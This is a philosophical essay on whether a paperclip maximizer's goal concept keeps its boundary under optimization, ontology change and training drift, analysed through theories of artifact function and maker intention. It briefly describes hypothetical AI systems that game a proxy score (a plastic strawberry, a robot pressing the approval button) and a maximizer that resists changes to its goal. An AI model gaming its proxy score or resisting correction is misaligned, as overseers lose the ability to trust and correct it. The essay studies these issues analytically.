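# Do learned goal concepts keep their boundaries under optimization? Artifact kinds as a test case

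## What a goal concept is and three ways its boundary can move

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an artificial agent whose only goal is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. Writers on AI safety use it to illustrate how a capable agent with a harmless-sounding goal could do enormous damage. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, whose only goal is to manufacture paperclips. Its well-meaning programmers made a mistake in designing its goal system, and it converts the whole planet, and later more and more of space, into factories. It would also resist any attempt to change its goal.

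The example usually serves to show what such an agent would destroy. It also raises a question about the product: which objects would the agent count as paperclips, and would a person agree? The wiki entry LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* states the goal precisely enough to show where the question enters. The agent's utility, the number by which it ranks outcomes, is linear in the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. In symbols:

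U(w) = Σ d(x), summed over every x in w that is a paperclip,

where w is a possible history of the universe and d(x) is the time for which the object x exists. Everything in the formula is arithmetic except the words "is a paperclip", and those words fix which objects enter the sum. Size earns nothing. An ordinary steel clip weighs about a gram, so if a wire of a billionth of a gram also passes, and lasts as long, the same gram of steel yields a billion entries in place of one. By the agent's own ranking, full-sized clips are then a waste of steel.

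The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* credits the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with first raising the example on a mailing list. He later preferred to speak of "squiggles", tiny molecular shapes that have no value to anyone and happen to resemble paperclips. Many readers had taken the story to be about an AI that people instructed to make paperclips, which would illustrate outer alignment failure, in which people specify the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said he meant inner alignment failure, in which people try to give the system some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary from outside. The new word discourages the first reading because people would not ask for squiggles. Bostrom's published version, in which programmers make a design error, is closer to the outer reading. Neither version isolates an intermediate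 case, in which people ask for paperclips and the agent acquires a concept that matches theirs on every clip they have ever shown it but differs on the molecular wires.

### Goal concepts, proxy scores and four test items

*Goal-concept identification*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, uses "concept" to mean anything that classifies states of the world, sharply or by degrees, into positive and negative instances. A goal concept is the rule by which an agent sorts outcomes into those that fulfil its goal and those that do not. The extension of a concept is the set of all things that fall under it. Two different rules can classify nearly everything in an office drawer the same way. For example, the extensions of "steel wire bent into the usual double loop" and "thing that grips loose sheets without piercing them" differ only on unusual objects.

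In Arbital's running example, someone wants an agent to deliver a real strawberry and not a plastic fake. Arbital sets aside philosophical doubts about what "strawberry" ought to mean, on the grounds that people have a serviceable sense of which things are definitely strawberries, "so long as nobody is deliberately trying to fool it". But a strong optimizer can cause the same problem without trying to fool anybody. If a fake satisfies the rule for what counts as a strawberry and is easier to deliver, a search for easy ways to satisfy the rule will find the fake.

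A commenter on the same page asked how communicating a goal concept differs from communicating a goal. The answer was that the concept goes to an agent that will then optimize for it, which is a more demanding use than ordinary classification. The commenter had earlier asked for at least a rough model of the whole system, and was told that the notion of a separable goal is "more ephemeral" in a neural network trained by reinforcement. This limitation affects any evidence from trained systems, because researchers can seldom read a goal concept directly from a network. They instead measure something related, such as a second network that scores outputs or a pattern of internal activity that tracks a category.

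In Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, one person places objects on a pedestal in front of an AI's webcam, and a second person presses a button on seeing what looks like a strawberry. After training, the AI may make objects of its own. A convincing plastic strawberry would then get the button pressed, and so would a small robot that sprouts legs, runs to the button and presses it. The button press is a proxy score, the measurable score that a search raises in place of the intended goal. Optimization pressure is how strongly a search favours high-scoring options over what would have occurred without it. Picking the best of a billion objects applies far more pressure than picking the better of two.

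Four objects will serve as test items for rival accounts of what a paperclip is.

| Item | Clip shape | Can hold paper | Made on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: an ordinary clip | yes | yes | yes |
| B: a microscopic clip-shaped wire | yes | no | yes |
| C: a magnetic holder | no | yes | yes |
| D: a full-sized clip-shaped wire formed by accident | yes | yes | no |

A rule based on shape admits A, B and D. A rule based on what the object can do admits A, C and D, while a rule that requires a device someone made to hold paper admits only A and C. All three rules admit A, so an agent that has seen only ordinary clips, with staples and pencils as counterexamples, has no evidence for choosing among them. A person who checks the agent's answers on ordinary clips will find no errors, whichever rule it uses.

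### Three ways the boundary can move

Search can take the agent to cases on which nobody checked the concept. The rule stays the same, but the agent applies it to different objects. Suppose an agent sorts by outline alone, and objects like B make up one in a million of its base distribution, the spread of outcomes it produces before anyone optimizes it. A search through a hundred candidates has about a 0.01 per cent chance of finding such an object. A search through ten million finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000, which is above 99.99 per cent, and will select it if B yields more score per gram. The concept's extension has not moved, since it contained B from the start. But the agent now produces objects from a different part of that extension, and to the people who asked for paperclips the result looks exactly like a change of meaning.

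A goal concept's boundary can move when the agent's world model changes. An agent's ontology is the set of entities and states its world model uses to describe the world. Suppose an agent's first model contains wires, sheets and desks, and its improved model contains only atoms and fields. "Wires that hold sheets together" is undefined in the new model until a person or procedure translates it. One translation might include any arrangement of iron atoms with the right outline, at any scale. Another might require enough spring force to grip a sheet, and therefore a minimum size. The two translations agree on A, but only the first includes B. The literature on ontological crises concerns agents in this position.

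Training can also change how a neural network encodes the concept. A network's concept of a paperclip, so far as it has one, consists of patterns of activity across many units, and further training changes the weights that produce those patterns. This is called representation drift. It may be harmless, since the new encoding may sort every object as the old one did, but it may also put B on the other side of the boundary. Drift also makes the concept harder to monitor, because an instrument fitted to the old patterns can fail while the sorting stays the same, or keep indicating no change after the sorting has changed.

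Each of these processes can contribute to the others. In the strawberry case, Arbital describes an AI that understands only fruit during development and later comes to understand the psychology of the person at the button. "Whatever makes this person press the button" then fits the training labels better than "strawberry" does, since it also accounts for the person's mistakes. The improved world model makes this rival concept available, further learning may favour it, and search will exploit the difference between the two concepts. An experimenter who sees only the resulting plastic strawberry cannot tell which of these steps caused the failure.

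A goal concept's boundary can move in all three ways even if the agent tries to preserve its goal. Bostrom argued that an agent with a clear top goal will not rid itself of that goal, because doing so would make the goal less likely to come about. The same reasoning on LessWrong has a self-modifying paperclip maximizer keeping its utility function, since any other would lead to fewer paperclips. This argument is sound, but it covers only deliberate change in an agent with what Bostrom calls a "definite, declarative goal-structure". An agent can discover B under an outline rule without changing its goal. An agent with a new ontology may still hold its old goal but be unable to apply it until the goal is translated. Training changes the agent from outside, whatever the agent would have chosen. A maximizer can therefore keep the word "paperclip" in its utility function while the objects it makes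 under that word stop being recognizable as paperclips.

### Why an artifact is a harder target than a substance

How serious this is depends partly on the kind of thing the agent pursues. Paperclip, like chair, is an artifact kind, or kind of made thing, which philosophers contrast with natural kinds such as gold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, the standard definition of an artifact is an object that somebody made intentionally, by modifying some material, for a purpose. The intention condition excludes by-products such as a woodcarver's shavings. The modification condition excludes a stick that someone picks up and throws for a dog, and the purpose condition excludes the scraps left when a person tears up a sheet of paper for no reason.

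On this definition, D is not an artifact, because nobody made it. B and C are artifacts if a maker shaped them for some purpose, but so is a teaspoon. The definition doesn't specify which artifacts are paperclips, so it can't settle whether B and C are paperclips.

It also produces an awkward result for machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, one may hesitate to credit a spider with intentions because its weaving is so instinctive, whereas a beaver building a dam is a better candidate. A similar question arises for a paperclip maximizer, though the entry discusses human artifacts and does not extend the point to AI. If the maximizer has no intentions, and its builders' intentions do not carry over to its products, then every wire it bends belongs with D, including wires that nobody could tell from A.

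Even for human makers, the conditions come in degrees. People can wear a path between a kitchen and a vegetable garden by walking there, and someone could make an identical path on purpose. A shell from the beach can become a paperweight, but it is unclear whether carrying it home modifies it, or washing it, or only polishing it. Dan Sperber concluded from such cases that "artifact" has no useful definition as a theoretical term. Philosophers have mostly responded with finer classifications. The borderline rarely matters for ordinary purposes, because few people care whether the shell counts as an artifact. It may matter more for a maximizer. If borderline objects take fewer resources to make than clear ones, a maximizer has a reason to produce them in bulk, and a small difference between its rule and the human one would then affect how nearly everything it makes is classified.

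The boundary of gold has much less room to move. A sample is gold if its atoms have 79 protons, which can be tested without knowing where the sample came from or what anyone thinks of it. An agent that accumulates gold might still tamper with the assay, which is the proxy score problem again. But gold has no counterpart to B, because a substance whose atoms have fewer protons is not gold, however easy it is to make. Other natural kinds are less sharply defined than gold. Biological species have no clear boundaries, and Muhammad Khalidi has described accepted kinds in chemistry and physiology whose membership is a matter of degree.

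With artifacts, the relevant facts may lie outside the object. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker imagined a cosmic ray that strikes a sheet of scrap metal in a swamp and leaves it red with white lettering. In her view, the result is not a stop sign, because no one who understood stop signs meant to make one. D is the same kind of case, with wire instead of sheet metal. Amie Thomasson goes further and makes membership in an artifact kind depend on the maker's intention and on whether it matches the concept that earlier makers had. Crawford Elder rejects this dependence on minds and holds that artifact kinds are as objective as natural ones, but he too requires a history in which people copied things of that shape because earlier ones performed well. On any of these accounts, two wires could match atom for atom and only one of them be a paperclip.

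Baker, Thomasson and Elder were arguing about whether ordinary objects and their kinds are real. They did not apply their accounts to optimizers, so what follows is an inference. If the accounts are even roughly right, an agent that examines only the object itself lacks the information to apply the human concept. It would also need to represent makers, users and past practice, which a powerful agent can alter. The maximizer that turns the earth into factories also removes everyone who might have used its output to hold paper. Whether that output still consists of paperclips then depends on whether the rule requires present users, past users, or only the capacity to hold paper if someone were there to use it.

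## Boundaries set by function

The rule that admits only A and C, the ordinary clip and the magnetic holder, sorts objects by what they are for. Many philosophers think that all artifact kinds work this way. Juvshik, in *Function Essentialism about Artifacts*, lists more than twenty who hold some version of the view, and divides it into two claims before rejecting both. One claim is that every artifact has a function. The other concerns kinds: for each artifact kind K there is a function F such that, necessarily,

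x is a K if and only if x has F.

"Function" here means what a thing is for, which is narrower than what it can do. A car can squeeze oranges by running over them, as Juvshik points out, but that is not what cars are for. D, the clip-shaped wire that formed by accident, can hold paper, but whether it is for holding paper depends on where an object's function comes from.

### Two sources of a proper function

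The philosopher Ruth Millikan traces an object's proper function to its history. A proper function is what a thing is supposed to do, so failing to do it is a malfunction. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) describes two ways an object can have one.

An object has the direct proper function of producing some effect if it is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier objects that had that effect, and if it exists because they had it. The copied properties must also have helped produce the effect. For example, earlier steel paper clips held sheets together, their double loop enabled them to do it, and manufacturers kept making that shape because it worked. Holding paper is therefore the function of an ordinary steel clip, even one that is never used.

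Not every regular effect of the earlier copies is a function. Millikan, in *Biofunctions*, requires a correlation between trait and effect, and a correlation needs negative cases as well as positive ones. There must have been actual competitors that lacked the trait and did worse. She borrows the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between what a process selects and what it selects for. Suppose every clip shape with a good grip also glinted. Buyers who chose clips for their grip would also have got the glint, but glinting would not be a function of clips, because it would not explain which shapes survived.

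An object gets a derived proper function from whatever produced it. If a device has the function of bringing about some effect by making things, its products inherit that effect as their function. In Millikan's example, a chameleon's pigment mechanism has the function of matching the skin to the background, so a shade of brown that no ancestor had can still have the function of hiding the animal. On her view human intentions work the same way, since their function is to bring about what the person intends. Someone who sets out to make a paper holder gives it the function of holding paper, even if nobody has made anything like it before.

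Millikan designed the theory to explain malfunction. A can opener may fail on every can and still be a can opener. Resemblance to working openers can't explain this. An opener built on a new principle may resemble none of them, and driftwood may look exactly like an oar without being one. The broken opener is still a can opener because it descends from openers that worked, or because someone made it to open cans.

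On this theory, if scattered molecules happened to form an exact duplicate of a living person, the duplicate's heart would not have the function of pumping blood. Millikan accepts that this strikes many people as wrong. She replies that her definition is theoretical, like that of water as H₂O, and that the duplicate's heart is comparable to fool's gold. She adds that nothing so complex has ever arisen without the right history. This last defence is much weaker for simple objects such as D, because a wire could accidentally bend into the shape of a clip in any scrapyard.

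### Copied kinds and system functions

Crawford Elder starts from the same sort of copying history but requires more of a kind's members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the members of what Elder calls a "copied kind" share a shape or make-up, a proper function, and a historically proper placement. Cats' whiskers form a copied kind, and so do floor lamps, which people reproduce because a light in the right place among the furniture helps them get around in the dark. The craftsman's intentions play a part, but Elder thinks the history of copying largely determines them. Since one history explains why the three properties occur together, agents with different world models might all discover the same cluster.

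Beth Preston keeps direct proper functions, drops derived ones, and adds a second kind, system functions. A plate's proper function is to hold food, but people also put plates under potted plants as saucers and stack them to press water out of tofu. Preston treats such uses as system functions, drawing on *Functional analysis*, in which Cummins identified a component's function with its contribution to some capacity of a larger system. A system function depends on which capacity someone wants to explain. Clouds, for example, have the function of producing rain in the water cycle, although rain is not their purpose. Cummins's account also leaves no room for malfunction, as Millikan objects, because a component that lacks the capacity lacks the function. Preston therefore still needs proper functions to explain what a plate is.

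None of these philosophers discusses the four test items. The verdicts below are inferences from their accounts, assuming that paperclips are for holding paper.

| Account | A: ordinary clip | B: microscopic wire | C: magnetic holder | D: accidental clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | paperclip | defective paperclip, if the maker was copying clips because they worked or meant it to hold paper; otherwise not | shares the function | no function |
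| Elder | paperclip | doubtful: clip-shaped, but never in a clip's place | separate kind | not a copy, so not a paperclip |
| Preston | paperclip | defective paperclip, if it is a copy of clips that people reproduced because they worked | shares the function once people have copied such holders for it | system function only, if someone uses it |
| Cummins alone | holds paper | does not hold paper | same function as A | same function as A |

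On Millikan's account, a functional rule may not exclude B, even though B can't hold anything. A broken can opener is still a can opener because of its history, and a paperclip that can't hold anything can still be a paperclip for the same reason. A maximizer could then make whichever defective clips take the fewest resources. Requiring every clip to work would exclude B, but it would also exclude an ordinary clip that someone has bent out of shape.

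### Prototypes, neckties and show boats

A new invention has no ancestors, so it can't have a direct proper function. If it also fails to work, it has no system function either. On Millikan's theory, the inventor's intention still gives it a derived function. Anyone who rejects derived functions must either accept that failed prototypes have no function or appeal to the inventor's intention in some other way.

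It may be tolerable to say that a single failed prototype has no function. This is harder to accept for artifacts with what Preston calls phantom functions, such as fertility talismans, which people have long made although they do not make anyone fertile. Juvshik recounts Preston's example of the beaked masks that doctors wore against the plague in the mistaken belief that bad air spread it. The masks were useless, yet people were still making them in the nineteenth century. A direct proper function requires past success, so the masks had no direct proper function, although they were obviously for protection. A natural answer is that they had a derived function, since their makers intended them to protect. But that answer gives intentions a larger role than Elder or Preston wants.

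Functions can also be too coarse to pick out kinds. Carrara and Vermaas (2008), in *The fine-grained metaphysics of artifactual and biological functional kinds*, discuss David Wiggins's objection that clocks may work by radically different mechanisms, so their common function reveals little about how any one of them behaves. Juvshik adds that chairs and stools both seat one person, and that corkscrews and two-pronged cork pullers both remove corks. A and C likewise share a function. Elder responds by tying function to structure and history, which yields narrower kinds. On his view, "winged corkscrew" is a kind but "corkscrew" is not. This keeps C apart from A, but by the same reasoning "paperclip" would cover a family of kinds, one for each design that manufacturers copy. Juvshik objects that the functional view was attractive as an account of everyday kinds, and that Elder's repair gives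 those kinds up.

A weaker claim is that all members of a kind share a function, which members of other kinds may also have. The psychologist Paul Bloom challenged this by imagining someone who builds a boat and intends it never to touch water. It still seems to be a boat. The philosopher Simon Evnine replies that it has the function of transport because it is a boat, and that the maker's private purpose merely suppresses that function. Juvshik disagrees, arguing that the maker could fairly rebuke anyone who launched it. This doesn't settle the matter, because Evnine can explain the rebuke by the maker's private purpose.

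Some artifacts seem to have no function. Elder concedes that neckties do not form a copied kind, because they appear to have no proper function. This is a large concession, since people recognize neckties easily and copy them faithfully. Juvshik adds doodles and the little sculptures that people twist out of paperclips. Randall Dipert, who defends the functional view, suggests that art always serves some human need, and one could extend this by treating the maker's reason for making any object as its function. The function of a paperclip sculpture would then be to relieve boredom. But someone might build a chair to calm down after a quarrel, and calming people would not be the chair's function. Juvshik is right that the reason for making a thing can differ from its function.

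Function essentialism therefore fails as a claim about all artifacts. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, argue that functions cannot be the basis of an account of artifacts, and Amie Thomasson bases her account on makers' intentions instead. Guengoer (2023) proposes that there are several correct ways of grouping things into artifact kinds. If so, grouping by function could be right for some purposes without being the only correct way. Paperclips are well suited to grouping by function because they are more like can openers than neckties. People make them for one job and can easily tell when they fail at it.

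### If clips multiply because a camera counts them

Selection history also allows a kind's function to change. The closest precedent is Carrara and Vermaas's example of aspirin. In the early twentieth century, people reproduced aspirin because it relieved pain. They later discovered that it also prevents blood clots, which gave them a second reason to make it. On a history-based theory, today's tablet has two functions and the early one had only one. If function also fixes the kind, the two tablets belong to different kinds even though they have the same chemical make-up. Carrara and Vermaas find this consequence interesting because it draws a distinction that experts have not drawn.

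Neither they nor the other philosophers discussed here apply the point to optimizers, so the following argument is an inference from their theories. Suppose that an optimizer runs a clip factory in which a camera counts clip-shaped outlines. It starts with ordinary clips, tries variations, keeps the designs that the camera counts, and copies them. After thousands of rounds, the factory is full of clips that have never touched paper and whose ancestors hadn't either. Since designs survived because the camera counted them, being counted is a direct proper function of the later clips. If the old function has lapsed and kinds follow functions, the later clips are no longer paperclips, even though the optimizer's sorting rule has not changed. This includes any clips that match A atom for atom.

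An ordinary manufacturer copies clips because they sell, but they sell because they hold paper. Millikan allows one trait to have a series of functions, each helping to bring about the next, so holding paper can lead to sales and sales to further copies. Counting clips by camera removes holding paper from this series. The argument depends on that method of counting, because if the optimizer instead tested each design on a stack of real sheets, being counted would be one more step in the series and the clips would keep their function.

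Selection for a trait also requires competitors that lack it. Suppose the optimizer tries 1,000 designs and copies the 400 that the camera counts, 300 of which can grip paper. Grip made no difference to which of the counted designs survived. In Sober's terms, there was selection of designs that grip paper, but no selection for grip. If the camera had counted all 1,000, being counted would have made no difference either, and an optimizer that then kept the cheapest designs would be selecting for low cost. A search in which every candidate already passes therefore gives the clips no new history of selection for being counted.

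Being counted can be a paperclip's function only if it is also an effect that the clip has. In LessWrong's formula for the paperclip maximizer, the agent counts the paperclips directly, without a camera. Such an agent copies a clip because it is a paperclip, and belonging to a kind is not an effect. The argument therefore applies more naturally to a system that responds to a proxy score than to the idealized maximizer. If the system uses a camera, there is no obvious reason why a clip's effect on a classifier could not be its function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Searle holds that money serves as a medium of exchange because people collectively accept it as money, whatever it is made of.

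For the later clips to stop being paperclips, they must also lose their old function. Aspirin gained a function and kept the one it had. If the clips do the same, someone who thinks the function of holding paper is enough to make them paperclips can still count them as paperclips. Millikan suggests that a trait with a changed use has probably been under more recent selection for that use. She also finds Peter Schwartz's proposal sensible, which is to count as functions only effects that a trait was selected for and still sometimes has. By that standard, clips in a factory without paper would have lost the old function. But she is equally willing to speak of functions that things almost never perform, such as that of the reflex that stops an infant's breathing in very cold water. Her theory doesn't specify when holding paper stops being the clips' function.

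Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, treats such lapses as a serious problem for history-based theories. Ostrich wings no longer have the function of flight, but they exist partly because the birds' ancestors flew. Similarly, the newest clip exists partly because clips were once useful in offices. Capraru proposes that a thing's function must also contribute to a state towards which its originators steer, as a homing pigeon steers towards its loft. If the optimizer is the clips' originator and steers towards a high count, being counted meets this condition and holding paper does not. Capraru's theory thus gives clearer support than Millikan's to the claim that the new function has replaced the old one.

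Derived functions give the opposite result. Suppose the optimizer's builders wanted clips that hold paper. Their intention had the function of producing such clips, and it led to the optimizer, which made the clips. Every clip then inherits holding paper as a derived function. On this reasoning, B is a defective paperclip from a defective machine. Millikan expects such cases, because a device that works under abnormal conditions may make products that can't do what they are supposed to do. A clip's direct and derived functions usually coincide, but here the direct function is being counted and the derived one is holding paper. Her two conditions do not determine which function fixes the kind.

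Millikan also warns that a derived function can look new when it is only part of an old one. A dog that fetches the newspaper, for example, is using its mouth to carry things, as dogs always have. Being counted could plausibly likewise be just how this factory approves clips as paper holders, as long as the camera's count tracks the ability to hold paper. That account fails once the optimizer finds B, because holding paper doesn't explain why B gets copied.

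Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that every theory of this type needs derived functions, though dropping them would simplify the argument. Preston does without them, so replacement seems to follow more directly on her account. However, she argues in *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective* that the biological notion of selection misidentifies proper functions and that fitness has no cultural counterpart. An optimizer's score is arguably closer to fitness than anything in human culture is. But Preston ties proper function to patterns of use as well as reproduction, and nobody uses these clips, so on her view they may have lost their old function without gaining a new one.

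If the optimizer has intentions of its own, being counted might already be a derived function of its first clip, even with no history of selection. But raising the count may be only the optimizer's reason for making the clip, as calming down was the maker's reason for building the chair after a quarrel. This objection doesn't apply to the selection argument. The optimizer keeps copying clips because the camera counted earlier ones, whereas the calming effect of earlier chairs on their makers is not why people keep copying chairs.

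The last premise, that a change of function is a change of kind, is the most open to dispute. Following Juvshik, one can say that the later copies of A are paperclips with an unusual function. If one accepts the premise, and the optimizer itself uses a history-based concept of a paperclip, then oddly, making copies to raise the count would gradually stop producing paperclips by the optimizer's own standard. To keep producing them, the optimizer would have to preserve a process in which designs survive because they hold paper.

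## Boundaries set by makers' intentions and shared norms

On Millikan's account, a failed prototype can have a function only through what its inventor intended. Amie Thomasson bases artifact kinds in general on the maker's intention, and treats function as one of several features a maker may have in mind. *Realism and Human Kinds* (Thomasson 2003) starts from Paul Bloom's proposal that chairs are the things people have successfully made with the intention that they belong to the same kind as earlier chairs. On one reading of this proposal, a maker might point at some chairs and intend to make "one of these, whatever they are". On the other, the maker might intend to make something that fits some idea of what chairs are like.

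Thomasson argues that it is not enough for a maker to point at existing examples and intend to make another. Bloom himself imagined a madman who heaps up a tiny pile of dirt, expecting people to sit on it, and a two-year-old who flattens some clay and calls it a cup, but neither has made what they meant to make. Pointing isn't necessary either, because the first knife-maker had no knives to point at, and separate cultures can invent the knife independently.

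### Thomasson's condition, clause by clause

On Thomasson's account, an object belongs to an artifact kind K only if it has a maker who meets four requirements:

1. The maker has a substantive concept of what Ks are.
2. That concept largely matches the concept of some group of earlier makers of Ks, if there were any.
3. The maker intends to realize the concept by giving the object features that matter to being a K.
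4. The intention largely succeeds.

A concept is substantive if it supplies criteria for success. Someone who claims to be making a "whitzool", but can say only that a whitzool is "one of these", isn't yet making any kind of thing. The criteria may concern function, structure, appearance or history, and they may form a loose cluster. Thomasson can therefore count something as a chair even if its maker wants it only for show.

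Success in making an artifact comes in degrees. If a potter tries to make a cup and the clay flies off the wheel, there is no cup, but if the result is a rough cylinder with a gap in its base, it may be a bad cup, even though it can't hold liquid.

The requirement that a maker's concept match that of earlier makers has a strict and a loose version. For strict kinds, such as Peking duck or the double-breasted waistcoat, the concepts must match exactly, and the condition is both necessary and sufficient. For everyday kinds, the concepts must largely match. Keys have changed from cut metal to plastic hotel cards, and if an exact match were required, the cards would not be keys. The loose version allows this gradual change but still excludes the madman, whose concept differs abruptly from that of every other chair-maker. However, it is only a necessary condition, so an object can meet it and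 still not be a K.

Thomasson later added norms of treatment to the features that makers have in mind. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sponges and paper towels both wipe up spills, but people rinse the sponge and throw the towel away. Juvshik, in *On the Social Nature of Artifacts*, reports Thomasson's similar contrast between a flag and a rag, which may differ only in how people ought to treat them. The maker of such a public artifact must intend, among other things, that a suitable audience can recognize which norms apply. Thomasson doesn't discuss paperclips, but they plausibly have modest norms too. People should slide a clip off without tearing the page and keep it for next time. Nobody could do either with B, the microscopic wire.

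### Creative acts, accepted statuses and use plans

Lynne Rudder Baker calls artifacts "intention-dependent" objects, meaning they can't exist without beings who have the relevant mental states. This is why her accidental stop sign isn't a real one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the builder of a real stop sign must also know how to construct it, intend it to do the job of a stop sign, and be reasonably successful. Unlike Thomasson, Baker thus ties the intention to a function.

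Simon Evnine locates an artifact's nature in the act that created it. Koslicki (2018) explains in *Artifacts* that, on his view, the same object could have come from different material, but not from a different agent or intention. The object gets its kind from the maker's intention and its function from the kind. It keeps both even when it doesn't work, because "a broken K is still a K".

John Searle's status functions depend on a group instead of a maker. The group accepts a rule of the form "X counts as Y in context C", and whatever fits the rule is then Y. For example, bills from a certain bureau count as money in the United States. Thomasson points out that the group can't be wrong about such a rule, since accepting it makes it true. If paperclips were like money, general acceptance of B as a paperclip would make it one. But Searle reserves status functions for jobs that an object's physical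 make-up can't guarantee, and gripping paper is a physical job.

Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas's ICE theory (for intention, causal role and evolution) is a theory of artifact functions, not artifact kinds, that combines intention with physical fact. In this theory, a designer works out a use plan, a series of actions by which someone can achieve a goal with the object. The designer must have grounds, based on the object's physical capacities, for believing that the plan will work, and must communicate it to users, who pass it on.

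None of these philosophers discusses the four test items, so the verdicts below are inferences. The verdicts for Searle and for Houkes and Vermaas concern only function.

| Account | A: ordinary clip | B: microscopic wire | C: magnetic holder | D: accidental clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomasson | paperclip | depends on how closely its maker's concept matches that of human makers | not a paperclip, if its maker had another kind in mind | not a paperclip, as it has no maker |
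| Baker | paperclip | at best a borderline case, and only if its maker meant it to hold paper | same proper function as A | not a paperclip |
| Evnine | paperclip | possibly a broken paperclip, if its maker was trying to make one | the kind its maker intended | not a paperclip until someone turns it into one |
| Searle | for holding paper | for holding paper, if its designer hoped it would | for holding paper | for holding paper once someone uses it that way |
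| Houkes and Vermaas | for holding paper | not for holding paper, as no sound plan could use it so | for holding paper | no function until someone devises a use plan |

The accounts divide over B much as the theories of function did, depending on how much room each makes for broken artifacts.

### Found objects, by-products and copying

Evnine accepts that Marcel Duchamp may have made a sculpture from a urinal merely by selecting it for exhibition. By the same reasoning, someone who finds D in a scrapyard and puts it in a desk drawer could turn it into a paperclip without bending it. Koslicki objects that this makes creation too easy. If a maker needn't alter the material and the product needn't work, nothing seems to stop someone from creating a broken thermometer by looking at a pen and declaring it a thermometer.

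Thomasson can reply that the pen has hardly any of the features that matter to being a thermometer, so the intention hasn't largely succeeded. If declaring were enough, a maximizer could most easily fill the universe with paperclips by declaring every grain of sand a broken one. The success requirement prevents that, but it is less help with B, which has the material and the outline.

Modification also comes in degrees, as with the shell that becomes a paperweight. Risto Hilpinen responds with intermediate classes: "naturefacts" for natural objects that people use unaltered, and "residue" for unintended by-products such as sawdust. D would count as residue if it fell from a machine. But someone still has to decide where each class ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main motive for these schemes is to defend the old distinction between artifacts and natural things.

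Paths and villages raise a different difficulty because they often form without anyone intending to make them. Thomasson concedes this and limits her theory to words that apply only to intended products, which excludes "path". It may also exclude "paperclip", because a person who needed to hold some papers together would probably accept D without asking where it came from. If so, her condition doesn't apply to "paperclip". Koslicki adds that the restriction leaves by-products unclassified, since they belong neither to the artifacts nor to any recognized natural kind.

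*Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority* (Koslicki 2023) raises a problem about mass-produced objects. It describes a baker who intends to bake twelve cookies without forming a separate intention for each. If an artifact's nature lies in the intention behind it, nothing in that nature distinguishes one cookie from the next. Evnine accepts this and gives the batch a single collective essence. The objection matters little here, because all twelve objects are still cookies, and a paperclip maximizer would need to know only what kind of object it had made and how many.

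Elder's deeper objection is that if a history of copying largely determines the craftsman's intentions, making doesn't begin with an intention. Beth Preston similarly argues that a culture reproduces the intention to make plates along with the plates. Thomasson's best evidence against this is coincidental invention. Two cultures with no contact can both make knives, and no shared history of copying explains why both products are knives. Elder could reply that these are two copied kinds that share a name. Both sides may be right about an agent that learned from human paperclips. Its concept of a paperclip would have come from a history of copying, and would then determine which features the agent copies next.

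### Whether an AI can be a maker

According to Koslicki, Thomasson confines artifacts to the intended products of human activity, which would exclude anything a maximizer made on its own initiative. But the four requirements don't mention humans, and according to an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on artifacts, intentional agency is not limited to humans. The question is then whether an artificial system can have the required intention and concept.

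The closest debate concerns AI and creativity. In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) discuss the widespread view that creativity requires intentional agency, which its defenders usually define as acting on goals that one consciously represents and desires. On this view, a person who knocks over paints and accidentally produces a beautiful picture has not been creative. Pearson and colleagues agree that generative AI lacks such agency, because it appears unable to represent or desire its outputs beforehand, but they deny that creativity requires it. They argue that creativity depends instead on a functional organization that could also produce novel and valuable things in other circumstances.

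Their reason for denying intentions to generative AI does not easily apply to the maximizer. By stipulation, the maximizer predicts which actions lead to more paperclips and chooses accordingly, so it represents paperclips before making them. It may not consciously desire them, but Thomasson doesn't include consciousness in her condition.

The idea of functional organization also suggests a way to find out what an artificial maker intends, although Pearson and colleagues do not apply it to artifact kinds. Suppose that two systems make identical paperclips until their steel supply becomes softer and clips of the usual shape no longer grip. If one system changes the shape until the clips grip again, grip is among the features it is trying to produce. If the other keeps making the old shape because the outline is unchanged, its concept of a paperclip doesn't include grip.

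Moruzzi, in *Big Tech is wrong*, argues that current AI systems cannot be authors because they lack the agency, responsibility and expression that authorship requires. This is more persuasive for pictures than for paperclips, since making a paperclip doesn't require expressing anything. However, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Creations of the Mind*, Jerrold Levinson thinks that the maker of an ordinary artifact, which would include a paperclip, needs a substantive conception of its kind, whereas an artist need only intend the work to be regarded as earlier art was. Irmak (2024), in *Artifacts Without Authors*, argues that generative AI already produces artifacts that have no author. If that is right, the maximizer's clips could be artifacts even without a maker, but Thomasson's theory could not classify them as paperclips, because there would be no maker's concept to classify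 them by.

The makers might instead be the people behind the machine. In a footnote on mechanical reproduction, Thomasson counts the designers of manufacturing machinery as makers, along with consumers who order products "under a quite specific description". For AI images, Vlaad similarly proposes that the developers and the person who wrote the prompt are joint authors.

Whether B counts as a paperclip depends largely on who its maker is. B is a failed attempt at a paperclip if the maker is the person who ordered paperclips for an office, because that person wanted something that grips, but it is exactly the intended product if the maker is an optimizer that sorts by outline. Treating the customer as the maker protects the boundary only as far as the order is specific. Thomasson herself notes that the concepts makers share are usually very incomplete, and few people who order paperclips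 specify that the clips must be large enough to see.

### When the maker could be mistaken

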